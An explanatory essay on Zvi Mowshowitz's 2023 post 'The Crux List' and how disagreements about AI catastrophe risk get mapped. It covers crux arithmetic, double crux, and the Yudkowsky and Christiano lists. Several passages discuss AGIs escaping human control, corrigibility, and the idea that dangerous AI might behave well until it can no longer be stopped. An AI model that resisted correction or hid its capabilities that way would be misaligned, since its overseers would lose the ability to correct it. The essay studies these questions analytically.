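# Zvi Mowshowitz's "The Crux List" and the practice of listing disagreements about AI risk

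## What a crux is, and how AI risk was being argued by spring 2023

*The Crux List* is a 2023 post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, published on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. It consists almost entirely of questions on which people disagree when they estimate how likely humanity is to lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and suffer a catastrophe as a result. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions differ and that is part of the dispute. Mowshowitz took the length of the list as evidence that there is "no compact central disagreement" about AI risk, only many smaller ones that affect each other.

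Mowshowitz is a former professional trader, game designer and startup founder, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. His blog covers many subjects, but its main focus is long weekly updates on AI.

The post grew out of a habit common on LessWrong, in which people who disagree try to name their "cruxes". The habit rests on the assumption that a disagreement has a structure that the people in it can find by looking. Mowshowitz's conclusion gives reason to doubt that the disagreement about AI risk has a structure simple enough for this to work.

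### Defining a crux

A crux is a question whose answer, if known, would noticeably change a person's view on a larger question. Cruxes differ from person to person. For example, a town councillor who opposes a new bridge because the riverbed may be unstable would change sides after a reassuring soil survey, but a colleague who opposes it because of its cost would not.

When the larger question is a probability, the definition can be exact. Let D be the catastrophe and C the disputed claim. P(D given C) is the probability a person assigns to D on the assumption that C is true, and P(D given not C) is the probability on the assumption that C is false. The size of the crux is the gap between the two:

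P(D given C) − P(D given not C)

If the gap is close to zero, C is not a crux for that person, even if it is interesting. Aryeh Englander's later post *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* (2024) uses much the same test. It treats a crux as a proposition whose truth or falsity would shift one's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by a non-trivial amount.

A person's overall estimate is the average of those two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely the person thinks C is:

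P(D) = P(C) × P(D given C) + P(not C) × P(D given not C)

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that the risk of catastrophe is 40% if C is true and 10% if C is false. Ana gives C a 90% chance and Ben gives it 10%. Their estimates are then:

Ana: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%

Ben: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%

They are 24 points apart, and their disagreement about C accounts for all of it. Learning whether C is true would bring them into agreement, because both would move to 40% if it is and to 10% if it isn't. Those two estimates are 30 points apart, and the two people differ by 80 points on how likely C is, which gives 0.8 × 30 = 24.

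If Ben still gave C a 10% chance but thought the risk would be only 15% even if C were true, his estimate would fall to 10.5%, which is 26.5 points below Ana's. If C then proved true, Ana would go to 40% and Ben to 15%, leaving them 25 points apart. C would be a large crux for Ana and a small one for Ben. They would disagree mostly about what follows from C, and evidence about whether C is true would do little to settle that.

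The gap also leaves out how likely C is. A claim that would raise someone's risk estimate by 60 points if true barely affects their current estimate if they give it one chance in a thousand. Englander's definition therefore also requires the proposition to have a non-trivial probability.

Some writers use the word for what would change a decision rather than a belief. *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions*, a LessWrong post about forecasting, calls a prediction "cruxy" when its outcome would change what the forecaster does. In its example, a colleague wanted to predict whether participants in a training workshop would still use the techniques months later. The author instead wanted to know whether anyone would pay for another workshop, because the decision to continue depended on that. By this standard, Ana and Ben might have no crux if they would support the same policy at either 37% or 13%. Mowshowitz's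 list and the formula above both concern beliefs about risk.

### Double crux, and Lewis's objection

The term spread from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. Duncan Sabien's *Double crux* (2017) gave the first full public account of a method that CFAR staff had been developing for resolving disagreements. In this method, the two sides search for a double crux, a question that is a crux for both of them.

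Two people start from a disagreement, which may only be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%. They make it concrete by defining their terms and choosing a specific case. "Should Steve be more sociable?" becomes "Should Steve have said hello when he got off the elevator yesterday?" Each then works out separately what would change their own mind, and they compare answers. They are looking for a statement B that they also disagree about and that both their positions depend on.

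In Sabien's example, two people disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. The proposed crux, B, might be that uniforms soften class distinctions because rich and poor students can no longer judge each other by their clothes. Before going further, the two are supposed to imagine B settled each way and check whether they would really change their minds about uniforms. Hesitation suggests that B was not the crux. If B passes this check, they can treat it as the new disagreement and look for a crux beneath it, continuing until they reach something they can look up or test.

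Sabien counted the discovery of B as progress even if nobody ever settles it, because both people now agree that A is true if B is true and false otherwise. In the formula, they agree on the conditional probabilities, which are 1 given B and 0 without it, and differ only over P(B). This is the most extreme form of Ana and Ben's original situation.

Gregory Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argued that this situation is rare. On difficult subjects, a careful person usually weighs many considerations for and against a belief, and the belief doesn't depend on any single one. For example, Lewis would probably remain sceptical about the existence of God if the argument from evil failed, and a believer who came to accept that argument could reasonably go on believing for other reasons. If single cruxes are uncommon, cruxes that two opponents share must be much less common.

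If Ana and Ben's 24-point gap is spread evenly over eight unrelated questions, completely resolving any one of them narrows the gap by three points, which neither of them would describe as changing their mind.

A consideration can also be a crux for only one side of a disagreement. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman over whether one AI safety organisation was doing good research. Losing it would have changed Lewis's opinion substantially, but Shulman could have lost and kept a favourable view on other grounds. Lewis also pointed out that if any shift in confidence counts as a change of mind, every consideration that supports a belief becomes a crux for it, and the word no longer distinguishes some considerations from others. The formula has the same problem, because whether a three-point gap is "noticeable" is a matter of choice, and a low enough threshold will produce a list of any length.

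As an alternative, Lewis described how good philosophers argue. Each side offers its strongest considerations, and together they rank these by how much their confidence depends on each. They discuss the considerations in that order, move on when a topic is no longer productive, and don't expect to agree by the end.

Sabien's account in the CFAR text had partly allowed for the objection. It advises people who each have something like "eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient" to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best, but it offers no method for handling such cases.

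A teacher of the technique at CFAR workshops replied to Lewis at more length, agreeing that people often fail to find a double crux and that a one-sided crux is useful anyway. But the teacher argued that many reasons can still depend on a single assumption. Someone may have dozens of reasons, from textbooks to school experiments, for believing that objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared, and all of them become irrelevant if that person learns they are standing on the moon. Two people who seem to disagree about everything may differ on one background assumption that neither has thought to mention. The teacher described a real conversation about open borders in which the dispute came down to whether many more people would immigrate, and the two participants settled that question with published statistics and a rough estimate.

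The moon example shows that a hidden crux can exist, but how often one does is an empirical question, and neither side had a count. Another defender of the method said they would value it highly if people could find double cruxes in 40 to 70% of disagreements. The teacher's own experience suggests the method has limits, since most of the complete resolutions the teacher could recall were between CFAR staff, and the ideal case was a quick disagreement about what to do between two people with similar goals. Arguments about AI catastrophe are mostly between people who have held their views for years, and they concern events for which there are no statistics. Lewis seems to have the stronger argument on this subject, although CFAR's text lists existential risk among the topics where the method could help.

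The term "crux" spread further than the double crux technique. *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")*, another LessWrong post, observed that the technique was hardly used beyond circles close to CFAR. The workshop teacher thought the most valuable thing participants took home was the term, a short name for whatever would change your mind.

### Lists and replies before the post

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah made an early attempt to apply this way of thinking to AI. "Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment" diagrammed contested hypotheses and the connections between them so that researchers could locate their disagreements. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend.

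By 2022 the best-known documents in the argument were lists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades, posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which numbered his reasons to expect that alignment will fail and everyone will die. One is that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, because a failure at a dangerous level of capability leaves nobody to try again. Another is that no single group can solve the problem by declining to build AGI, because computing hardware is everywhere, knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading, and others would reach the same capability within a couple of years. A third is that developers train systems by rewarding or penalising their outputs, and nobody knows how to use this to make a system care about particular things in the outside world.

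Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied with his own list, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". It opened with 19 points of agreement, including many of the claims that make the problem urgent, and then listed his disagreements. In the discussion that followed, Christiano put the risk of losing control this way at more like 20% than 99.99%, and the risk of extinction somewhat lower.

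Christiano and Yudkowsky remained very far apart despite nineteen agreements. Neither list shows how much each item contributes to the gap between their views, so a reader who became convinced that Christiano was right on some point could not tell how much to change their own overall view. People could also agree on a claim but give it different weight. Christiano had agreed with Yudkowsky that governments might respond uselessly to a risk that everyone acknowledged. One reader accepted this as literally true but also saw a decent chance of a useful response, citing the difference between the early American and Taiwanese reactions to COVID-19.

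Readers were using the vocabulary of cruxes by then, and one answered Yudkowsky's list with a list of their own cruxes. This reader argued that humans dominate other animals mainly through accumulated culture and coordination, and only secondarily through raw intelligence. The first AGIs would arrive in a world that already had both culture and coordination, so their advantage over people would be smaller than ours over chimpanzees. Another commenter accepted the premise but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that AGIs could read each other's source code, exchange information very quickly and copy themselves, so they should win easily if coordination is what matters. A further reply questioned whether early systems would have these abilities unless developers deliberately trained them in. The first two agreed about C but found that they disagreed about P(D given C), as in the altered version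 of Ana and Ben.

The debate also offered little to test. A researcher who had debated Yudkowsky reported pressing him for predictions rather than explanations of past events. Yudkowsky seemed puzzled that this mattered, and the researcher came away trusting Yudkowsky's intuitions less. Sabien's method depends on turning a dispute into something observable, but the two did not agree that this was necessary.

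Mowshowitz later listed difficulties very similar to Yudkowsky's in the alignment part of *The Crux List*, but he asked how big a problem each one is instead of asserting it.

### The Open Philanthropy contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, offered money for this kind of argument. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays on either the probability that someone develops AGI by 1 January 2043, or the probability that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system. For the contest, AGI meant roughly AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less. Open Philanthropy planned to divide $225,000 among six winners, and entries were due by 31 May 2023.

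The judges were employees of the funder, Open Philanthropy. According to the contest terms, their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50% (Open Philanthropy, 2023). To succeed, an essay could either change these estimates or "clarify a concept or identify a crux" in a way that showed what further research would be worth doing.

David Thorstad objected that a panel of insiders would tend to confirm the views it already held, and that judges from the wider field would make the result more credible. An organiser shared the worry about groupthink but kept the panel, because the contest was meant to update Open Philanthropy's own thinking and outsiders' judgments could not easily substitute for its own. This is consistent if a crux belongs to a particular person, but it also means that the contest would find this funder's cruxes, which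 may not be anyone else's. The same organiser mentioned a separate project with people who disagreed about AI risk, which he hoped would produce "a consensus of cruxes".

The wording of the question about catastrophe was open to dispute. One reader asked whether an existential catastrophe had to be something like extinction or could also be a future much worse than it could have been. The reader also asked whether "loss of control" covered a whole ecosystem of AI systems or only a single one.

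Mowshowitz's introduction to *The Crux List* closely follows the contest's question. It describes the list as bearing on the chance of catastrophe "from loss of control of AGI", or on that chance "conditional on AGI being developed". A commenter on LessWrong compared the list's questions with those in "my own contest entry". Entrants sometimes labelled their essays with the contest's name, as in *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, which put the probability of catastrophe from loss of control at about 6%. *The Crux List* never mentions the contest and gives no probability of its own. The contest very probably shaped how Mowshowitz framed the post, but the resemblance does not establish that he submitted it or wrote it to accompany another entry.

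## What the post asks, section by section

Mowshowitz posted *The Crux List* on 31 May 2023, the last day for entries to the Open Philanthropy contest. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, shows three more of his posts with the same time stamp. One of them, *To Predict What Happens, Ask What Happens*, was his contest entry. In another, *Stages of Survival*, he explained how the entry differed from *The Crux List*. The entry focused on the questions most likely to change the minds of the people he wanted to persuade, presumably the judges, while in *The Crux List* he tried to collect disputes of every size.

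For a question to get onto the list, Mowshowitz had to be very uncertain about it or have met strong disagreement with his view. Changing one's mind about it also had to be able to change at least one person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Any gap between the two conditional probabilities, however small, meets this second condition, whereas Englander's test requires a non-trivial gap. Because the first condition depends on Mowshowitz's own doubts and arguments, the list would omit a question if he and everyone he argued with gave the same confident answer, even if they were all wrong.

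"The Crux List" has roughly thirty main questions, with several hundred more beneath them. Mowshowitz still called it "highly incomplete", asked readers for additions, and advised them to go to the parts that interested them instead of reading straight through.

### Which futures count as a catastrophe

The list opens with a sixteen-part question about which worlds are catastrophic. Mowshowitz asked whether it would be a catastrophe if humanity never seeks the stars, if someone sets up a permanent dictatorship, or if people die out voluntarily, slowly and pleasantly. He also asked whether the value in a future could come from AGIs instead of people. He cited a Twitter thread in which people disagreed about most of 20 concrete scenarios.

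Because of disagreements like these, people with identical forecasts can give very different estimates of risk. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect a 10% chance of extinction, a 30% chance that people live comfortably while AGIs decide everything beyond Earth, and a 60% chance that people stay in charge. If Ana counts the second outcome as a catastrophe and Ben doesn't, she reports a 40% risk and he reports 10%. Discoveries about AI wouldn't settle whether that outcome should count as a catastrophe.

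Mowshowitz thought it would be more correct to ask how valuable each future is than to sort futures into two bins. If Ana thinks the powerless future is worth 30% as much as the best one and Ben thinks it is worth 90%, their expected losses are 31% and 13%. They still disagree, but the whole gap clearly comes from how much they value the powerless future.

His second main question is which causes of catastrophe count. Two governments might each keep full control of their AGIs and use them to fight a war that destroys civilisation. The contest question, as Schukraft and Favaloro worded it, covered only catastrophes due to loss of control over an AGI system, so a strict reader would exclude this war. Mowshowitz left open whether it should count, and also whether to count a world that gives up AGI and needs a dystopia to enforce the ban.

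Mowshowitz wrote that readers who only wanted to know what would happen could skip the first two questions and start at the third. He thought it was usually better to ask "what happens?" than how likely a particular outcome is, because people often choose an outcome they hope for and reason backwards from it.

### Whether people could survive alongside AGIs

Several of the following questions apply to a world in which AGIs exist and people don't fully control them. One is whether people could survive because AGIs keep a system of property rights and law among themselves. Mowshowitz split this into whether such a system would last, whether it would still cover people if it did, and how well similar protections have worked for populations without power. Historians could already say something about the third question, but the first two concern a society that nobody has observed.

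He also asked whether people could still control the future if they didn't control most AGIs. People might start out owning most resources and keep them because courts continue to enforce property rights. Competition among AGIs might be so intense that none makes a profit or accumulates anything. Or people might tax AGIs heavily. His follow-up questions are mostly about whether any of this would last, and in particular what would stop resources from steadily passing to the AGIs.

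Other questions in this part are about whether people would be willing to act. Mowshowitz asked whether major governments would support shutting down an uncontrolled AGI, how much economic damage people would accept to do it, and how long they would be willing to switch off the internet. He also asked about "pivotal acts", drastic steps that would stop anyone from building more AGIs, and whether such acts would require a surveillance state.

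### One branch from top to bottom

"Is intelligence a big deal?" has one of the longest sets of sub-questions. Mowshowitz first asked whether smarter entities tend to outcompete less intelligent ones, then whether there might be a plateau around the human level, above which more intelligence doesn't help much. This led him to a claim he called disputed, that beyond some modest level, more intelligent people don't earn more or have better lives. If that is true, the reason might be that very intelligent people face social penalties or tend to have other things wrong with them, and he asked whether each reason would also apply to machines.

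In the same branch, Mowshowitz asked, "Is a corporation or government or nation a superintelligence, in the same meaningful sense?" If so, people have lived with superintelligences for centuries, which could be a reason for calm. He then asked whether corporations are "actually kind of dumb", whether they can change when they need to, and whether a corporation is an agent or "just a bunch of people". He also asked whether AGIs would have the practical advantages of human groups, since AGIs can exist in many copies. So a person could accept that corporations are superintelligences and still expect AGIs to be much more dangerous.

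Questions this far down a branch are usually small cruxes. Suppose settling the corporation question would move someone's confidence that intelligence is a large advantage by 20 percentage points, and settling whether it is one would move their estimate of catastrophe by 30 points. If the corporation question affects their estimate only through that belief, settling it moves the estimate by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. Another 20-point step in between would reduce that to 1.2 points.

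A question can matter more than this if it affects several branches. For example, in discussing AGIs controlling the future, Mowshowitz asks whether AGIs could coordinate with each other better than people can, and he refers back to that question when he discusses people keeping control.

### How AGI would arrive, and whether alignment is hard

Mowshowitz asked at what point a system would become an AGI. It might happen during the first training run, during later fine-tuning, or after release, when outsiders add "scaffolding", meaning software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. OpenAI's newest model at the time was GPT-4, and he asked how likely a model worthy of the name GPT-5 was to become an AGI with the right scaffolding. The timing matters because tests before release offer little protection if dangerous abilities appear only afterwards.

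He also asked how fast "takeoff" would be, meaning how quickly AI capabilities would grow around the arrival of AGI. He then questioned whether this was the right question, since the speed might simply depend on the circumstances in which someone builds AGI.

The part on alignment begins with neutral questions about what people mean by the word, whether the concept is coherent, and whether people must get it right on the first try. Mowshowitz then asked how big a problem each difficulty on Yudkowsky's list is. The 22 entries that follow are mostly assertions, such as "Alignment lacks a simple core", "We have no idea how our current AIs work" and "Corrigibility, which is anti-natural". Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down.

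Someone who thinks developers can train corrigibility into a system without much trouble has no good way to answer that entry. In the previous section's notation, Mowshowitz assumed that C is true and asked how much it raises the risk, but many of Yudkowsky's critics dispute C.

In the preamble to the original list, *AGI Ruin* (2022), in the copy published by his research institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky explained that people have different ideas about why AGI would be survivable, and that each wants different points addressed first. After several failed attempts at a well-organised list, he settled for a set of "individual rants", which he never meant as a neutral inventory. Mowshowitz similarly explained that his own list is long because people focus on different things.

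The list spells out most of a pessimist's reasons but gives less detail on hopeful views about alignment. Mowshowitz asked whether alignment might be "natural or easy, or at least tractable", and he discussed at some length whether human values might be a "natural abstraction", a concept that a system picks up simply by learning to predict the world, as it might pick up the concept of a tree. He also asked whether people could use one aligned AI to align more capable ones. For the many other proposals, he left joke placeholders, with "[Countably infinite examples]" for the reasonable ones and "[Uncountably infinite examples]" for the bad ones. An optimist with a specific proposal will therefore probably have to add it to the list.

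### Reasoning about the future, warning shots and governments

Some disagreements about AI risk are about how to reason about unprecedented events. Mowshowitz asked who has the burden of proof, whether people who expect a catastrophe must describe a specific scenario, and, if they do, whether a critic may multiply together the probabilities of its steps.

A scenario with six steps, each 70% likely given the ones before it, has a probability of 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%. The total risk also includes every other route to catastrophe, so a critic who treats 12% as the total has assumed that there are no others. But a person who refuses to describe any scenario gives the critic nothing to check.

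The wording is most one-sided near the end of the list. No one would answer yes to "Are all who warn of doom always automatically to be assumed to be wrong?" or "Is everyone who ever claims anything always selling something?" A serious position close to these is that people should usually defer to experts and remember how many past predictions of doom failed, but someone who holds it would not recognise it in these questions. Mowshowitz is fairer earlier in the list, where he asks how much modesty is required and what a person needs before going against a social consensus.

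He wrote surprisingly little about when AGI will arrive, which was the contest's other question. He noted that people's timelines differ and that this affects the chances of a good outcome, and he asked how much further developers could push existing models without training larger ones.

The post gave more attention to warning shots, which are limited, visible AI failures that show what a more capable system might do. Mowshowitz asked which kinds are likely, whether regulators, customers or AI companies would respond, and whether people would change what counts as a warning shot to avoid admitting that one had happened. He also asked whether a lack of warning shots would be strong evidence that there is little to worry about. It would be if dangerous AI tends to fail visibly before it becomes very capable. But if dangerous AI tends to behave well until it can no longer be stopped, the evidence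 would be much weaker, because there would be few warning shots whether or not AI was dangerous.

On governments, Mowshowitz asked whether AI would become a partisan issue and which party would take which side, how effective fear of China would be, and whether regulators would slow the development of AGI or mostly just make useful products worse. Limiting the computing power used for training would require the cooperation of companies such as TSMC, which makes the chips, and Nvidia, which designs them, and he asked what it would take to get that cooperation. For AI companies, the main question is what they would do if they noticed that a new model could become an AGI. They might announce it or hide it, and they might press ahead because they believed someone else soon would. He also asked whether that belief would be correct. He described this part as only a sketch.

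### Five kinds of question

Mowshowitz grouped his questions by subject, so each group mixes questions that people would have to settle in different ways. Sorting the questions by how people would settle them makes these differences easier to see.

| Kind | Example from the list | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What do we mean by alignment? | An agreement about how to use the word |
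| Value | Would a slow, voluntary and pleasant extinction be a catastrophe? | Reflection and moral argument, if anything |
| Fact | Do people above a modest level of intelligence stop earning more? | Data that researchers have or could collect |
| Forecast | Will AI regulation become a partisan issue? | Waiting |
| Method of reasoning | May a critic multiply the probabilities of a scenario's steps? | Logic, and the track records of different methods |

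Forecasts are the largest group of questions, and most of them are conditional. Nobody will find out whether AGIs would respect human property unless AGIs escape human control, and by then the answer will be of little use for deciding whether to build them. The questions about politics and warning shots are easier to test, because people can see the answers while they still have choices to make. Sabien's version of double crux requires something both sides can look up or observe, so it suits these questions and the questions of fact much better than questions of value.

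Many of the forecasts also depend on definitions that the list leaves open. In the comments on Mowshowitz's LessWrong copy, one reader wanted to settle what "intelligence" means before anything else. Another pointed out that people on the forum used "AGI" both for a machine that can reason about a wide variety of problems and learn new things, which the reader thought GPT-4 more or less already was, and for a machine capable of wiping out humanity. A third proposed a threshold between the two, the point at which a system could reach superintelligence without further human research. The probability of catastrophe given AGI will be much higher under the second definition of AGI than under the first, because the second includes the ability to cause a catastrophe.

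Disagreements about method are probably the hardest to deal with. Someone who thinks nobody can know anything useful about the distant future will discount almost any argument about the other questions, and can discount an argument about method in the same way.

### The two companion posts

*Stages of Survival* supplies an order that the list lacks. In it, Mowshowitz arranged possible worlds in eight stages, according to how far AI has progressed and who controls it:

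- (a) No existing model could become an AGI without a new training run.
- (b) Such a model exists, but nobody knows how to turn it into an AGI.
- (c) Such a model exists, and people know how.
- (d) AGIs exist and people control all the capable ones.
- (e) People control some of the capable AGIs but not all.
- (f) Most AGIs are outside human control, yet people control the future.
- (g) AGIs control the future.
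- (h) AGIs also expand through space.

He subdivided most stages by whether one, a few, or many parties have access. By default the world drifts towards later letters and wider access, and going back is difficult. Survival therefore requires a stage that is both tolerable and stable, and a way to stop there.

The stages show when many of the questions on the list would matter. Limits on computing power matter at (a), where they might prevent the move to (b). Whether governments would be willing to shut down uncontrolled AGIs matters at (e), and whether human property rights would survive matters at (f) and (g). Mowshowitz found (f) close to contradictory. He wrote that anyone who gives it a meaningful chance of lasting has a crux with him, "or at least a strong definitional disagreement".

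One commenter objected that AGI might not be especially powerful. Matching one Einstein might take half a data centre's computing power, and the world would then look much like the present one. The commenter thought that such a world fits none of Mowshowitz's categories clearly, and that the categories exclude one another only if AGI brings almost godlike powers. The framework thus depends on an answer to "Is intelligence a big deal?", although Mowshowitz tried to keep disputed opinions out of it as far as possible. He was less careful in his conclusion, where he wrote that building an AGI without solving alignment "kills you".

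*Types and Degrees of Alignment* distinguishes different meanings of "alignment", a word Mowshowitz used loosely in the other post. It lists ten things an aligned AI might do, including exactly what its user says, what the user meant, what is best for the user, and what the public wants. These conflict, so no system can do all of them at once. He also graded alignment by how reliable it is. "Fragile" alignment, which he thought developers could already achieve, works under familiar conditions but often fails elsewhere. "Robust" alignment would survive unfamiliar conditions and deliberate interference, though he wasn't sure the concept was coherent.

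Two people who disagree about how hard alignment is may therefore have different targets in mind. How much alignment people need also depends on whether one AGI dominates or many compete. A dominant AGI could go on caring about people without being outcompeted, while one of many might lose out to rivals that devote no resources to human welfare.

Mowshowitz outlined another post on how difficult each form of alignment would be to achieve. He thought a neutral version of Yudkowsky's list would probably be valuable, especially if it included the cruxes behind each difficulty and each proposed solution. But he had run out of time and considered the project intractable for now, so he left the 22 assertions in *The Crux List* instead.

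## The case for a long list, and how readers answered it

Mowshowitz thought people disagree so widely about AI risk, and are so confident on each side, partly because the debate has no compact central disagreement. In his account, they bring different instincts, experience and knowledge to many separate disputes.

Many small disputes can together keep two people far apart. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% and an optimist puts it at 5%. Their odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 19, so the pessimist's odds are 171 times the optimist's. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 5.14, which is the gap between them in log-odds and can be divided among questions. If 20 questions contribute equally, each accounts for about 0.26 of the gap, and settling one multiplies or divides someone's odds by about 1.29.

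| Questions settled in the pessimist's favour | The optimist's estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 6.4% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 15 | 71% |
| 20 | 90% |

An optimist who loses the first argument and updates correctly is still only at 6.4%. The pessimist might well take this for stubbornness.

The example assumes that the optimist gives the hopeful answer to all 20 questions and the pessimist gives the gloomy one. If both had answered by tossing a coin, most of their differences would cancel out, and they would typically end up at about 32% and 50%. So a large number of disputes isn't enough to produce a very wide gap. Each person's answers also have to lean the same way from one question to the next, and something must cause that, perhaps a general attitude to new technology or a single background assumption of the kind the CFAR teacher illustrated with the moon. Mowshowitz's mention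 of differing instincts allows for a shared cause, but that would itself be a fairly compact disagreement.

His thesis explains people's confidence less well, since a person who knows that hundreds of questions are open should usually be less sure. Part of the explanation may be that people don't know the questions are open. Mowshowitz warned readers that they might find questions on the list whose answers they had always assumed were obvious. Someone who has never noticed a question has in effect answered it with certainty. If a forecast depends on three such answers all being right, and each deserves only 80% confidence, the forecast deserves about 51%.

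### Naming cruxes before arguing about them

Mowshowitz invited readers to post cruxes missing from the list, "with or without saying what your answers are", so they could name a crux without arguing about it. This was the closest he came to setting rules for debate.

Mowshowitz argued that a list is useful because it can show people considerations they have missed, and because other people's proposals sometimes contain good ideas. He also said that even a bad objection is worth knowing about in advance if people are going to raise it. In replies on LessWrong, he added that every item was either something people had relied on in discussions he had seen or joined, or something that could change his own view.

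These reasons seem to imply that two people should compare their cruxes before they start arguing, although he didn't write that. If Ben is optimistic because he trusts governments to shut down a dangerous system, Ana could spend an hour convincing him that alignment is hard without changing his estimate much. If they had spent a few minutes with a list first, she would have known to talk about governments. This requires less than a double crux, because Ana only has to find out what Ben's view depends on, even if her own view depends on something else.

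Mowshowitz also limited what the method is for. He advised asking "what happens?" when the goal is "to figure things out rather than locate a dispute", and a list of cruxes mainly helps locate disputes. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that their crux is whether AGIs would respect human property rights. They might argue about it at length and consider only futures that one of them had already proposed. The last main question in "The Crux List" is "What happens?", and it has no sub-questions.

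### "If everything is a crux, is anything a crux?"

When a reader on LessWrong asked this under the post, Mowshowitz answered, "No, not in general, which is one of the main points". He had written the list partly to show that nobody could deal with a large share of the debates and objections by addressing any one thing.

The reader's question resembles Lewis's complaint that a loose enough definition makes every consideration a crux. Mowshowitz accepted the point and treated it as a finding about AI risk. But the length of the list is weak evidence for that finding, because he included a question if it could change even one person's estimate. Many questions can pass that test even if a few of them account for most of the disagreement. Suppose one of the 20 questions in the example above accounted for 40% of the gap. The list would be the same, but settling that question in the pessimist's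 favour would move the optimist from 5% to 29%, so it would be a sensible place to start.

Mowshowitz agreed that the questions differ in importance. He told another reader that many were unlikely to be crucial to the overall picture. He didn't mark which ones, so a reader with only an hour has no guidance about which questions to focus on.

The list also pools the disagreements of many people. Ana and Ben might differ only about whether alignment is hard, while two of their friends differ only about whether governments would act. Each pair would have one compact disagreement that double crux might find, but a list drawn from both pairs would have two entries, and a list drawn from hundreds of pairs could be very long. This is compatible with Mowshowitz's comment that no single answer would handle most debates. His introduction can be read as making a stronger claim, that individual disputes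 also have no central disagreement, which the list can't establish.

A further difficulty is that the questions depend on one another. If AGIs never escape human control, it doesn't matter whether they would respect human property rights, so it makes sense to discuss control first. The list shows such links only through its nesting and some cross-references. Mowshowitz went further in *Stages of Survival*, where he called the difficulty of reliably keeping control over AGIs "a central crux" and wrote that surviving any of the stages would take some degree of alignment. This suggests that he had a view about which disagreement matters most, though he thought it was one of many. That disagreement is itself broad, because the dispute over the difficulty of alignment covers Yudkowsky's 22 assertions and many proposed solutions.

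Englander's *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* later recommended that people also give each crux a probability and say how it would change their estimate of the risk, which would supply the missing weights.

### Other responses on LessWrong and Substack

The response was small. On LessWrong the post received 72 points and 19 comments, some of them about a broken link at the top. A post about AI values from the same day, "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", received 137 points and 85 comments. Mowshowitz had hoped to keep expanding the list if it proved useful enough, but no later edition seems to exist, and the LessWrong copy still opens with a note that he hasn't had time to format it properly.

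The longest exchange began with the reader who wanted to define intelligence before discussing anything else. This reader distinguished "direct" from "amortized" optimisation. A system that optimises directly searches for a good answer to each new problem, as a chess program does when it examines possible moves. An amortised system has learned from earlier problems and answers without a fresh search. What people expect from a more intelligent machine could depend on which kind they have in mind. One reply suggested checking whether the list already implied this question or should include it as a sub-question.

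Another commenter thought a rough definition of intelligence was good enough. People used to identify fire by pointing at the shiny thing that burns you, and they did better than those who built elaborate theories about phlogiston, a substance that turned out not to exist. But this commenter wanted a precise definition of AGI. The first reader found that odd, because AGI is defined in terms of intelligence and can't be defined more precisely than intelligence is.

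Another commenter tested the proposed threshold for AGI, the ability to reach superintelligence without further human research, on a hypothetical system that improves itself by trial and error. The system starts 1,000 points below an average person on a scale of how well it chooses actions. Its first 100-point gain takes a week, and each later gain takes five times as long as the one before. It meets the definition but would need about 47,000 years to match an average person. The proposer conceded that natural selection would qualify too, and added a requirement that the system discover within a few years the theoretical science that people might otherwise reach by the year 3000.

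The exchange partly supports Mowshowitz's view of the subject. Within a few comments, a question meant to come before all the others had turned into several, including one about the speed of self-improvement, which was already on the list in another form. But people can discuss other questions, such as how long governments would be willing to switch off the internet, without first agreeing on definitions such as what intelligence is.

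One reader planned to go through the list and answer at least every main question with "yes", "no", "it depends" or a short phrase. They expected to find some questions they were confident about, some they had barely considered, and some they thought unimportant. Such answers from several people would have shown where they differed, but nobody posted a complete set in the thread.

On Substack, a reader contributed 14 questions about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. They included whether a model's size makes it harder to understand, how easy it is to identify the main thing a component of a model does, and how easy it is to prove that the component does nothing else. Such a proof is probably much harder, and it matters more if a system might be hiding something. The reader also asked whether good interpretability would be enough for alignment. The nearest entry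 among the alignment difficulties on Mowshowitz's list is the flat assertion that nobody knows how current AIs work, so these questions filled a gap. The same reader had been building software for collecting agreement and disagreement from many people and offered to run a survey, but nothing came of the offer in the thread.

### Zoellner's reply

About ten hours after the list appeared, Logan Zoellner posted "Re: The Crux List" on LessWrong, where it received 11 points and no comments. Zoellner enjoyed the list and concluded from it that P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, depends on many details of the universe that people mostly can't know in advance.

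Zoellner added five cruxes:

- whether AI favours attackers or defenders in war
- whether it is harder to improve AI's capabilities or its ethics
- whether AI centralises power
- how hard it is to emulate human minds
- whether the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true

For most of these questions, he gave a reason why either answer would be good news. For example, if AI centralises power, nobody needs to worry about a lone madman, and if it decentralises power, that is good too because concentrated power is generally bad. He wrote that the answers are practically impossible to know in advance and that knowing them should change P(doom) a lot.

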